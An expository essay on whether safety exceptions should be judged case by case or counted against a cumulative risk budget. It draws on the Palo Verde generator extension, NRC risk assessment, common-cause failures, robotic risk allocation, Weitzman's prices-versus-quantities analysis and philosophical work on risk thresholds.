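# Cumulative risk budgets versus case-by-case review of safety exceptions

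## Safety exceptions and two ways of deciding on them

Organisations that run dangerous systems sometimes permit temporary or permanent departures from safety requirements. These are called safety exceptions, though some fields use other names, such as the "waivers" NASA granted for the Space Shuttle. An organisation can judge each exception on its merits, or it can count all of them against one fixed allowance of risk and grant no more once the allowance is used up. A broken diesel engine in Arizona is a good example because the regulator's papers show how the regulator used the first method and contain enough numbers to try out the second.

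### A generator under repair

Each of the three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators, which power its safety equipment if the electricity grid fails. On 15 December 2016, one of Unit 3's generators broke apart during a routine test. The licence let the reactor keep running for ten days with one generator out of service, but the repair would take longer. On 21 December the owner, Arizona Public Service, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, for a one-time extension to 21 days.

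NRC staff agreed two days later. *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (Lewis, 2016) says they considered the need for the change, the remaining sources of power, the safety margin, and the precautions promised by the owner, Arizona Public Service. The company would bring in three portable generators, in addition to two already kept on site for a total blackout, and would schedule no optional maintenance on the surviving emergency generator or the lines to the grid. The staff found no significant increase in the probability or consequences of an accident. They would evaluate any request for more time "on its own merits".

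This is case-by-case review, in which the reviewer judges each exception by its own added risk, without counting the others. The owner returned on 30 December to ask for 62 days. The notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, describes this second request as "risk-informed", meaning it relied on calculated risk, whereas the first had relied mainly on engineering judgment. The NRC approved it on 4 January 2017. Randazzo (2017) reported in *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup* that the reactor ran for a total of 57 days with the generator out.

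Case-by-case review can also end without an exception. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Leaks*, a critical account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the owner of the Cook plant in Michigan asked for 65 days after a similar failure in 2015. After NRC staff asked hard questions, the owner withdrew the request and shut the reactor down. At Palo Verde, according to Lochbaum, the two approvals drew two formal dissents from inside the NRC. The dissent argued that the reviewers had ignored one accident, a simultaneous loss of cooling water and grid power. A working generator would have started and powered all its safety equipment in 40 seconds, while workers would need at least 20 minutes to start the substitutes by hand. This dispute was about the merits of one exception, so no method of adding exceptions together would have settled it.

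A cumulative risk budget is a fixed allowance of added risk, so the reviewer must also consider how much of it is left. The organisation counts every exception against the budget, and once the allowance is used up, further exceptions stop or go to a higher authority. A ledger records the exceptions granted, the amount each one used and the amount that remains. The ledger measures these amounts in a unit of account, which may be a plain count, hours of exposure, weighted points or an estimated probability.

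### Where the numbers come from

At a nuclear plant, the estimated probability comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that computes accident frequency from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts choose the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor's core. They list the events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree maps the ways the plant might respond, and fault trees show which combinations of failed parts would disable each safety system. Analysts also include probabilities for human mistakes. For every sequence that ends in core damage, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of the failures that follow. The sum of these results is the core damage frequency, the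 estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. It has an uncertainty range because the data are imperfect and a plant is more complicated than any model of it.

A simple example with invented figures shows why a missing generator matters so much. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 25 years, that each of its two generators fails to start one time in 50, and that with neither running the operators fail to save the core one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, and this sequence destroys the core 0.16 times in a million years. With one generator dismantled, the figure is fifty times higher, at 8 times in a million years. This still assumes that the generators fail independently. If the fault that broke one is also present in the other (engineers call this a common-cause failure), the true figure is even higher.

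Soon after the breakdown, an NRC analyst estimated the added core damage probability at 3.7 in a million, according to the NRC's special inspection report, *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017). The analyst assumed a common cause, though the owner's later review of the station's other engines found no shared fault. The analyst also took the exposure to be 30 days, the time since the engine had last run under load. A longer exposure would have raised the estimate, while credit for the portable generators and the other precautions would have lowered it.

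The estimate is rough, but it is good enough to track risk against a budget. Spread evenly over 30 days, it comes to about 0.12 in a million per day. Palo Verde had no annual budget of this kind, but suppose it had one of 5 in a million, and counted against it every day beyond the ten that the licence allowed. The extension to 21 days uses 1.4 and leaves 3.6. The extension to 62 days needs a further 5.1, so the reviewer has to refuse it or pass it to a higher authority, however good the reasons for it. If the plant had already used 4 on an unrelated pump repair in the spring, even the first extension would have exceeded the budget. On the other hand, with the full 5 available and precautions that halved the daily risk, both extensions would fit. Even with a fixed budget, someone still has to estimate how much risk each exception adds.

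### The baseline

Added risk is risk added to something. The baseline is the state of the system, and its level of risk, against which an exception is measured. The NRC grants another sort of temporary permission, under which a plant may briefly stay outside the terms of its licence while the licence itself stays as it was. The manual for these permissions, the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), gives the calculation:

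added core damage probability = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline core damage frequency) × duration

In the toy plant, ten days with one generator would add (8 − 0.16) × 10/365, or about 0.21 in a million. The manual's baseline is a reactor with nothing else out for testing or maintenance. A working plant often has something out, so the same condition would show a smaller increase if measured from an average day.

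The imaginary ledger for Palo Verde also involved a choice of this sort. It left out the first ten days because the rule permits them, although the generator was just as useless on day five as on day fifteen. The ten-day limit was itself fairly new. The reactor's original 1987 licence allowed 72 hours. Arizona Public Service requested a permanent ten-day limit in its *Extension of EDG AOT License Amendment Request*, and the NRC approved it in December 2006. A ledger that counts only days beyond the limit would not show this change to the rule. Under the old limit, the December 2016 request would have been for 18 extra days instead of 11.

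### Exceptions in force and risk already run

An exception is in force while it still applies and so still adds risk. Risk already run is the added chance of an accident in a period that has passed without one. Unit 3's exception was in force while the unit ran on one generator, and it stopped adding risk once the repaired engine returned to service. By then, the chance of an accident had been higher than usual for 57 days, and no accident had happened. The analyst's 3.7 in a million was all risk already run, since it covered the 30 days before anyone knew that the generator would fail.

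A budget may limit either the exceptions currently in force or the risk already taken. Finishing a repair frees room for the next request under the first kind of limit, but not under the second, because the risk taken before the repair still counts against the budget.

Nuclear plants have instruments for both approaches. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial for the Electric Power Research Institute, describes software with two types of gauge. The first shows the ratio of current risk to the baseline, and a plant might set its red line at twenty times the baseline. Measures of the second type "act like tanks that fill up over time", accumulating added risk towards a red line that is typically 1 in 100,000.

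The two gauges can give very different readings. In a reactor with a baseline risk of one core damage accident in 100,000 years, a fault that multiplies the risk thirtyfold for an hour sends the first gauge into the red but adds about 0.03 in a million to the second. A fault that doubles the risk and goes uncorrected for a year brings the second gauge to its red line, while the first stays far below its own.

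A cap on risk already run needs a reset, an event or date at which the organisation restores the budget, because accumulated risk would otherwise eventually use it up. Weglian mentions resetting it every week, to match the maintenance schedule, or whenever risk has fallen back close enough to the baseline. A cap on exceptions in force doesn't need a reset, because each exception's share becomes available again when the exception ends. A permanent exception takes up its share of that cap indefinitely. Under a cap on risk already run, it draws on each new allowance as soon as the old one expires.

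### Counting, weighing and capping

People who propose to "keep track of exceptions" may mean counting them, weighing the risk of each, or capping the total. An organisation can do one without the others.

The operator of the Hatch plant in Georgia proposed limiting the number of times an exception could be used. In *License Amendment Request to Revise the Required Actions of Technical Specifications 3.8.1*, Gayheart (2020) asked the NRC for 19 days instead of 14 to overhaul certain diesel generators (DGs), with the restriction "Only applicable once per DG". This limit is easy to check, but it treats every use alike, whether the grid is steady that week or close to failing, so the request came with a separate risk assessment and a list of precautions.

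Weighing puts a figure on the risk of each exception. In 2006 the operator of the Columbia plant in Washington State wanted 14 days instead of 72 hours to repair either of two diesel generators. This was a permanent change to the rule, but the risk of an exception is calculated the same way. According to *Columbia Generating Station* (Benney, 2006), one planned 14-day outage would add 0.28 in a million to the probability of core damage for one generator and 0.29 in a million for the other. These figures exclude fires, which the operator analysed separately. The NRC's guideline for a single outage was 0.5 in a million, so both figures were well below it.

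A yearly guideline also counted an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. Columbia assumed that each generator would use the longer period once per fuel cycle, which came to 670 days of operation. Two outages then add 0.57 in a million per cycle, or 0.31 per year, which meets the guideline. If the plant had instead used the longer period four times per generator in each cycle, each outage would still have added less than 0.3 in a million and passed the test for a single outage, but the yearly increase would have been 1.24 in a million, above the guideline. The evaluation worked because it combined the risk from each outage with an assumed number of outages and a yearly guideline. The review also checked the cumulative effect of earlier risk-based changes at the plant, so case-by-case review can take more account of past changes in practice than its definition suggests.

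A cap can also count exceptions without weighting them by risk. A rule of "no more than five exceptions at a time" allows five serious exceptions but blocks a trivial sixth. Carefully weighing each exception without a cap keeps each one under its own threshold but doesn't limit how many there are.

At Columbia the gap is easy to see because analysts had a model of the plant and could put each outage on a common scale. Most organisations that grant exceptions have no such model, but they still have to decide when a series of individually acceptable exceptions needs its own limit. The same question arises for AI because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and their developers ask for many small relaxations of safeguards, such as wider network access or a shorter review. Each request often has a good reason behind it, and whoever approves them may see only one at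 a time.

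## How small risks combine

Suppose an organisation allows a safety exception only if it adds no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident this year. It has 200 exceptions in force, and each adds a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each risk is a tenth of the limit, but together they add up to about a 2% chance of an accident, which is twenty times the limit for a single exception.

To get this figure, start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If exception i causes an accident with probability pᵢ, it causes none with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the exceptions are independent, the chance that none of them causes an accident is the product of all these terms, so

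chance of at least one accident = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If 200 exceptions each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 1.98%. Adding the 200 probabilities gives 2%, which is slightly too high because the sum counts a year with two accidents twice. The overcount grows with the total. For a thousand exceptions at 1 in 1,000 each, the probabilities add up to 100%, while the true chance is 63%.

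The sum of the pᵢ can overstate the combined risk but never understate it, provided each pᵢ is the chance of an accident in which exception i plays a part, assessed with all the other exceptions in place. Every accident that the exceptions cause then involves at least one of them, so the sum counts it at least once. By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

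If each exception may add a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, n exceptions can add up to n/1,000, and this ceiling rises with every new exception. To hold the yearly total to 1%, the organisation could allow at most ten exceptions a year, or cap the total risk and let the individual risks vary. A per-case limit alone also rewards people for splitting requests. An exception that adds a risk of 1 in 200 exceeds the limit, but it passes if split into ten requests of 1 in 2,000 each.

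### Two missing backups

The sum can be wrong because separate reviews can produce risk figures that shouldn't be added together. Suppose a system needs emergency help once in ten years on average. Two independent backups can provide it, and each fails one time in 100. An accident happens when the system needs help and both backups fail.

| Backups in service | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |
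| One | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

One team asks to run without backup A, and another asks to run without backup B. Each reviewer compares the request with the system as designed and finds that it would raise the yearly accident risk from 0.00001 to 0.001, an increase of 0.00099. Adding both increases to the baseline gives about 0.002, or one accident in 500 years. If both requests are approved, however, the system has no backup and will have an accident about once in ten years, so the estimate is 50 times too low.

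Both reviewers did the arithmetic correctly, but each assumed that the other backup was available. Boole's inequality still holds if the reviewers use the correct probabilities. With both backups gone, each exception contributes to every accident, so each pᵢ is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. This is twice the true rate, so it errs on the safe side.

Reviewers can get the correct total by recomputing the risk of the whole configuration for each request. A second reviewer who starts from the system as it now stands will see that one backup is already missing and that removing the other adds 0.099. The two increases then sum to 0.09999, the correct total. But the second request uses a hundred times as much of the budget as the first, only because it came second. If the first backup returns to service, the remaining exception adds only 0.00099, so reviewers need to recompute the ledger when exceptions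 end as well as when they begin.

The NRC took up this problem for real reactors in 1985. According to the NRC's *Issue 117*, the operating rules in a plant's licence mainly covered simultaneous outages of duplicate equipment, or of systems that do similar jobs. Maintenance crews could still take out two dissimilar components that happened to matter in the same accident. The analysts split the chance that each component is unavailable into a part due to failure (f) and a part due to testing or maintenance (m):

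A × B = (A_f + A_m)(B_f + B_m) = A_f B_f + A_f B_m + A_m B_f + A_m B_m

The last term is the chance that both components are out for maintenance at once, and better scheduling could remove it. In the risk model for the Grand Gulf reactor, eight accident sequences contained such a term, and together these terms contributed about 1.4 core melts in a million years of operation. That figure is a long-run average, and the risk during a double outage is much higher. The NRC also noted that risk assessments might understate maintenance times by up to a factor of five. Since the last term multiplies two such times, it could be up to 25 times too low.

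The proposed remedy was a control-room computer that would recalculate the core-melt frequency for whatever equipment was currently out. The British had developed a comparable system for their gas-cooled reactors, which used two thresholds. Operators should shut down quickly above the upper threshold, could carry on for a limited time between the two, and could carry on indefinitely below the lower one. The NRC dropped *Issue 117* as a separate item because a broader review of operating rules covered it. The software that Weglian describes now makes this kind of calculation, and plants' rules also restrict the loss of a whole safety function.

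### Shared causes

The backups example left out common-cause failures, although real backups often share a manufacturer, a fuel supply or a maintenance crew. Suppose 1% of each backup's failures also disable the other. Shared failures then take out both backups one time in 10,000, about as often as independent failures do, so the accident rate with both in service doubles. If 10% of failures are shared, the rate is nearly eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

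Engineers usually estimate the shared fraction from failure records by dividing the number of failure events that disabled exactly k components in a group by the group's total number of failure events (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*). For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of events disable two at once. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or abnormal temperature, the figure is 3.5%. These fractions are getting harder to estimate because shared failures have become rarer. US reactors recorded 164 from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020.

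*System Study* (Ma, 2025) calculates how often emergency power would fail at US reactors that need one of two generators (or equivalent sources) to work. On average, the system fails to start about 9 times in 10,000, and fails to start or keep running for 24 hours about 30 times in 10,000. By comparison, two independent backups that each fail one time in 100 would both fail one time in 10,000. Shared causes explain only part of the difference, since Ma's figures also include maintenance and failures in cooling and switchgear.

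A shared cause makes accidents more frequent when an accident requires several things to fail together. When any single failure is enough, it makes accidents less frequent but larger. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, studied a site with two similar reactors, where adding the two core damage frequencies counts an accident at both reactors twice. The correct figure for the site is

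site frequency = frequency for reactor 1 + frequency for reactor 2 − frequency of damage to both

Overall, the frequency of damage to both reactors was 10% of the frequency for a single reactor, so adding the two reactors' frequencies overstates the frequency of an accident by only about 5%. In the strongest earthquakes, that figure was 90 to 100%, so the sum is nearly double the true frequency, but almost any accident would involve both reactors.

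If the 200 exceptions are independent, the chance of at least one accident this year is 1.98%, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose instead that the only risk is a hidden flaw shared by all 200, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident under every exception at once. The chance of any accident falls to 1 in 10,000, but 200 accidents would then happen together. The expected number of accidents is 0.02 in both cases. The sum of the pᵢ gives this expected number however the exceptions are related, so a ledger that records only the sum would show the same figure for both. An organisation that could survive one accident but not 200 would also need a limit on exceptions that depend on the same thing.

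### Shared errors in the estimates

The risk estimates for physically unrelated exceptions may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose each figure of 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance of being ten times too low. If the errors are independent, about 20 of the 200 figures will be wrong, and the total will be about 3.8%, almost always between 3% and 4.6%. If all 200 figures rest on one assumption, they are right or wrong together, so the total has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 20%. The average is still 3.8%, but the organisation now has a 10% chance of being far over its budget, and adding more exceptions that rest on the same assumption won't make the errors cancel out.

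With backups, a shared error also raises the average accident rate. Suppose the analysts think each of two backups is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 1.9%, and that the true rate is the same for both. The average failure rate is 1%, as before. But the chance that both fail is the square of the true rate, and the two possible squares average 1.81 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The estimated accident rate rises by 81%, although nothing physical connects the backups.

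### Dividing one allowance among many steps

Robotics researchers have a well-developed method for allocating a fixed risk budget. Wind, currents and imperfect sensors push a robot off course, so no path its planner chooses is perfectly safe. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of failure at each step. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any failure over the whole journey, which is usually what the operator cares about. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) illustrates the idea with a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall.

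The joint probability is hard to compute directly, so planners use Boole's inequality. They give each step t a limit δₜ and require the limits to add up to no more than the total allowance Δ. If every step stays within its limit, the risk of the whole journey stays within Δ. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this decomposition to the mathematician András Prékopa and compares it to dividing up a scarce resource.

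An equal division is safe but wasteful. The car gains a lot of time by passing close to the wall at a corner and almost none by doing so on a straight, so a good driver saves risk on the straights and spends it at the corner. Iterative risk allocation is a procedure for finding such a division. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a set of MIT course notes, go through it in plain terms. Here it is with invented numbers, for a journey of five steps and a total allowance of 5%:

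1. Divide the allowance equally, so that each step gets 1%.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin. A smaller share or a less certain position means a wider margin. If position errors follow a normal distribution, a 1% share means staying 2.33 standard deviations from the wall.
3. Find the best path that stays outside the margins, using an ordinary planner that ignores chance.
4. See where the path touches a margin. Suppose it does so only at the corner, which uses its full 1%, while the other four steps each run a risk of only 0.2%.
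5. Take back part of what those four steps aren't using. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much: the new share is α × the old share + (1 − α) × the actual risk. With α at 0.5, each of the four drops to 0.6%, which frees 1.6% in all.
6. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touched a margin. The corner now has 2.6%, and its margin shrinks to 1.94 standard deviations.
7. Plan again from step 2. Stop when the path no longer improves noticeably, or when the path touches every margin or none.

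The new path is never worse than the old one, because taking back unused risk leaves the old path permissible and narrowing the margin at the corner only allows more paths. But the procedure stops once the path touches every margin, so it can miss the best division of the risk.

Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the floor of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older, more cautious method kept the vehicle 99 metres up on average and used almost none of the permitted risk. Iterative risk allocation lowered the average to 55 metres, with a 3.7% chance of a collision. A third method, based on random sampling, reached 51 metres, but its collision risk was 8.5%, over the limit. Later that year, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams ran the procedure on 237 random problems and found that it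 used an average of 3.78 percentage points of a 5% allowance. Part of the allowance goes unused because Boole's inequality counts a path that would fail at several steps once for each of those steps.

For safety exceptions, the equivalent would be a periodic review that takes back unused allowance and moves it to where it does the most good. This would be harder for an organisation than for a planner, partly because people may resist losing their allowance. A planner also sees the whole path before the robot moves, whereas requests for exceptions arrive one at a time, and later ones may depend on how earlier ones turned out. Privacy researchers study this situation as adaptive composition.

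Later work has extended the method to groups of agents acting together. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* uses a market-based version. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025), many robots share one risk allowance, and the planner moves risk between them when one can't find a route within its share.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compared three ways of dividing the same total risk among the steps of a plan. Putting more of the risk in later steps led to an actual violation rate of 1.74%, while putting more in earlier steps led to a rate of 0.25% and much more cautious control. Two plans with the same risk budget can therefore differ sevenfold in actual risk. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) distinguishes allocated risk from true risk and treats a small gap between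 them as the mark of a good solution.

Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, criticise methods that alternate between dividing the risk and choosing how the robot corrects its course, because the alternation may not settle on even a locally best answer. They instead prepare a set of correction rules in advance, then choose a rule and divide the risk in a single optimisation. The equal split is still used, partly because it is simple. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses one for part of its risk, which makes the calculation easier but the result somewhat more cautious.

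Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for AI systems in use, with separate allowances for datasets, hardware and models. The combined estimated risk must stay within the combined allowance, so one component can exceed its allowance if the others stay far enough below theirs. They include any interaction between components in the component figures, and they describe the three-way split as a first approximation. They would keep updating the estimates from the system's observed behaviour. That helps when a problem shows in behaviour, but the system with two missing backups would behave normally until it needed one, which happens once in ten years on average.

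## Whether earlier exceptions should count against a new one

Suppose a plant has had four safety exceptions this year, all of them reasonable, and a fifth request arrives that is just as good. Under a cumulative risk budget, the reviewer may have to refuse it because the allowance has run out. A defender of case-by-case review can give three reasons why this would be a mistake:

- Risk already run cannot be undone, so it shouldn't affect the next decision.
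- A good exception is no worse for coming late. If it deserved approval in January, it deserves approval in November.
- Any fixed total is arbitrary. Nobody can say why the allowance should be 5 in a million instead of 6.

If all three are right, the reviewer should weigh only the new request's risk against its benefit. How sound they are depends largely on whether the earlier exceptions are still in force.

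### Sunk risk, late requests and arbitrary totals

Palo Verde's 57 days of extra risk ended when its generator returned to service, and refusing the plant's next request would not have made those days safer. Economists reason the same way about sunk costs, which shouldn't affect later decisions because nobody can recover the money. But an exception still in force is different, because the organisation can avoid the remaining risk by ending the exception early.

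The sunk-risk argument does not always justify ignoring exceptions that have ended. Suppose an organisation promises its neighbours in January that exceptions will add no more than 1% to the chance of an accident that year. It then grants 20 exceptions that never overlap, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. At each request the earlier risk is sunk and the new risk is small, yet the total for the year comes to about 2%. The promise covered all of that risk, so the organisation can keep it only if reviewers go on counting risk that has passed.

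Past exceptions can also be evidence about the next one. If a plant's last four repairs all overran, the fifth probably will too. The absence of an accident is much weaker evidence. Suppose reviewers put the risk of an exception at 1 in 100, with a 10% chance that the true figure is ten times higher. If the exception ends without an accident, that 10% falls only to 9.2% under Bayes' rule.

The point about late requests holds when exceptions don't affect each other. But when a new exception would weaken defences against the same accident as one still in force, as with the two missing backups, the new request is riskier to grant, and even a reviewer with no risk budget should refuse it more readily.

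One objection to a cumulative budget is that its total is arbitrary. Philosophers make the same objection to moral thresholds. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. But a limit on each exception is open to this objection too. If the budget covers exceptions currently in force, an organisation can sometimes base the total on something physical, such as how many backups it has. If it covers risk already run, the organisation also has to choose a period. A plant that uses 7 units of risk one year and 3 the next exceeds a budget of 5 a year but stays within a budget of 10 every two years.

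### A price for risk

A method from economics can limit total risk while requests are still judged one at a time. Suppose five requests arrive in this order, and the organisation can accept a total risk of 8. The units are invented, and the risks add up.

| Request | Risk | Benefit | Benefit per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
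| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

If the organisation approves requests in order until the allowance runs out, it approves the first two and gets a benefit of 10. The other three have the same total risk as those two, 8, but a benefit of 23. The complaint about late requests is therefore partly justified for this budget, because the organisation rejects the best requests for coming last.

Now suppose the organisation charges a price, λ, for each unit of risk and approves any request whose benefit at least covers the charge:

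approve request i if bᵢ ≥ λrᵢ

Here bᵢ is the benefit and rᵢ the risk of request i. At a threshold of 1.75 units of benefit per unit of risk, the first two requests would each need a benefit of 7, but their benefits are only 4 and 6. The other three all meet the threshold. Although the reviewer considers each request separately, the approved requests together use exactly 8 units of risk and yield 23 units of benefit.

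No other selection within the cap has a larger total benefit. A request's surplus is its benefit minus its charge, and the surpluses of the approved requests total 23 − 14 = 9. Since the rule approves every request with a positive surplus and none with a negative one, no other selection has a larger total surplus. A selection with a total risk of at most 8 has total charges of at most 14, so its benefit can't exceed 9 + 14 = 23.

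Economists call λ a shadow price because it measures how much benefit would be gained or lost per unit of risk if the limit changed slightly. In this example, raising the cap from 8 to 12 would allow the second request, which adds a benefit of 6 for 4 units of risk, or 1.5 per unit. Lowering the cap to 5 would exclude the fourth request, which loses 2 per unit. Any λ between 1.5 and 2 therefore gives the same result as the best use of the budget.

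That minimum ratio of benefit to risk is hard to find before the requests arrive. At a minimum of 1, the organisation approves all five requests (the first just meets it) and runs a total risk of 16, twice the cap. At 2.5, it approves only the third and fifth and leaves 3 units of risk unused. Reviewers can apply the minimum without checking the ledger, but whoever sets it needs either a ledger or a good forecast.

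An organisation can also use a price and a cap together. With a price of 1.2 and no cap, it would approve every request but the first, for a total risk of 12. If it adds a cap of 8, it approves the second and third requests and then has too little of the cap left for any of the others. The benefit is 15, well short of 23, but the total risk is only 7.

Sometimes no minimum benefit per unit of risk selects the best set of requests. If the cap on total risk were 4, the best choice would be to approve only the third request, for a benefit of 9. But any minimum low enough to admit the third request also admits the fifth, which brings the total risk to 5. This happens because a request can't be partly approved. With many small requests, the problem nearly disappears.

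### When a cap is safer than a price

The economist Weitzman compared the two methods in general in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A planner who knows all the costs and benefits can get the same result by setting a price or a quantity, given some technical conditions that rule out lumps like the one above. Setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. This is a good answer to the complaint that a fixed total is arbitrary, because a planner who can't justify a total can't justify a price either.

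The methods differ when the planner is uncertain. Weitzman's planner wants the right amount of some good, such as clean air. Here the good is safety. Its cost is the value of the exceptions that the organisation gives up, and its benefit is the harm from accidents that it avoids. If simple quadratic curves describe costs and benefits near the planned amount, the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

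Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

The variance σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of safety. C″ is how fast that cost rises as safety increases, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes. A price is better if Δ is positive, and a cap is better if the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises.

Suppose the organisation plans for a total risk of 8. At that level, it expects one more unit of risk to allow exceptions worth 2 and cause 2 units of harm. The value of exceptions per unit of risk falls by 0.5 with each further unit, and is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than expected. Under a cap, the total stays at 8. Under a price of 2 per unit of risk, the total rises to 10 when exceptions are worth more than expected and falls to 6 when they are worth less. If every unit of risk does the same harm, the price does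 better than the cap by 1 on average. If each further unit does 2 more harm than the one before, the price does worse by 3 on average.

For small, unrelated exceptions, expected harm grows almost in proportion to the total risk, so a price is better than a cap under Weitzman's formula. A cap is better when harm rises steeply, for instance when an organisation could survive one accident but not two, or when several exceptions weaken the same defence but reviewers assess each as if it were the only one. Weitzman's example of the steep case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be efficient, but too few planes might come.

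Weitzman thought that a price could go disastrously wrong in more situations than a quantity could. One is when costs are nearly flat, so that a small error in the price causes a large error in the amount. If forty pending requests all offer about 2 units of benefit per unit of risk, a price of 1.9 admits all of them and a price of 2.1 admits none. Another danger is that safety may cost most when it matters most. A power plant's operator may be most eager to keep running in a heat wave, when the grid is also under strain, and a price would then allow more exceptions at the worst time. But a price does better when many units have independent needs, because it directs the allowance to those that gain most from it.

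Who sets the number also matters. Weitzman expected an agency setting prices to be more flexible than a legislature setting quantities, but perhaps more likely to give in to special interests. He also noted that companies almost never use prices to manage their own divisions.

### When acceptable acts make an unacceptable set

Philosophers have encountered a similar problem. Absolutist moral theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good would come of them. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith asked how such a theory should apply when nobody knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Forbidding every act that might be of that kind would rule out almost everything, while forbidding only acts that are certain to be would rule out almost nothing. The natural compromise is to set a threshold and permit an act if the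 probability that it is of the forbidden kind falls below it.

In Jackson and Smith's counterexample, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a rifleman can stop them. His moral theory requires shooting a deliberate killer to save the victims but forbids shooting someone who is endangering others by accident. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of innocence exceeds 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then allowed on its own, but shooting both skiers is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

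A fixed risk limit for each safety exception has the same structure. It breaks a principle that Huemer (2010) identifies in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*: if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not a person does the other, then doing both should be appropriate. The principle does not apply when one act changes what the other will do. Huemer's example is a bomb that would be defused by cutting either of two wires but would explode if someone cut both. The two missing backups are a case of this kind. The skiers are harder to explain, because shooting one has no effect on the other.

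*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) discusses a reply from the philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who apply the threshold to each person at risk. In the example of two skiers, neither faces more than an 8% chance of being wrongly shot, and no individual faces the 15% chance that at least one of them will be. Lee-Stronach objects that several risks can fall on one person. A patient who has three treatments, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, faces a combined risk of about 14%. This matters for safety exceptions because the same neighbours bear the risk of everything a plant does, so a limit on the risk to each person is a cumulative budget.

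Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each person ignores how many people are at risk. Under a 10% limit, a soldier could not shoot a man with a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. But the soldier could destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million civilians, because each civilian would face only a 10% chance of death.

Tarsney argues that each choice should be judged separately and that a set of choices doesn't need its own verdict. This is the philosophical counterpart of case-by-case review, and Tarsney admits that it has a drawback. The rifleman may kill both skiers with one bullet if he could also shoot them separately, but not if his only shot would hit both, even though the deaths and the risks are the same. An organisation with this rule would approve ten small exceptions requested separately but refuse the same ten if it could grant them only as a package.

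### Counting over a lifetime

The obvious alternative is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts, which amounts to a cumulative risk budget. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose courts may run no more than a 5% risk of ever punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000. After about 1,000 convictions, the total risk reaches 5% and the courts have to stop convicting people, even though a large country holds far more trials than that.

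It is also unclear whose acts should count. If convictions by every jury count, each one makes the next harder to obtain. If only a jury's own convictions count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need stronger proof than a jury that has not. Tarsney makes a similar point about a lifetime "moral risk budget". Suppose a thousand people each run a 1% risk of killing someone to save ten others. If each of them may do so once, it seems odd that one person may not do so a thousand times.

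These are good objections to a fixed lifetime total, but they are weaker against the budgets that organisations use. A court system could limit wrongful convictions per thousand trials, and a plant can have a risk allowance for each year of operation. Tarsney's thousand acts would save 10,000 people and cause ten expected deaths, so almost any reasonable weighting of risk would allow them. The example shows that a total should depend on how much good the activity does. It is also easier to decide whose acts count together in an organisation, because the same managers are responsible for two teams at one plant, unlike two strangers.

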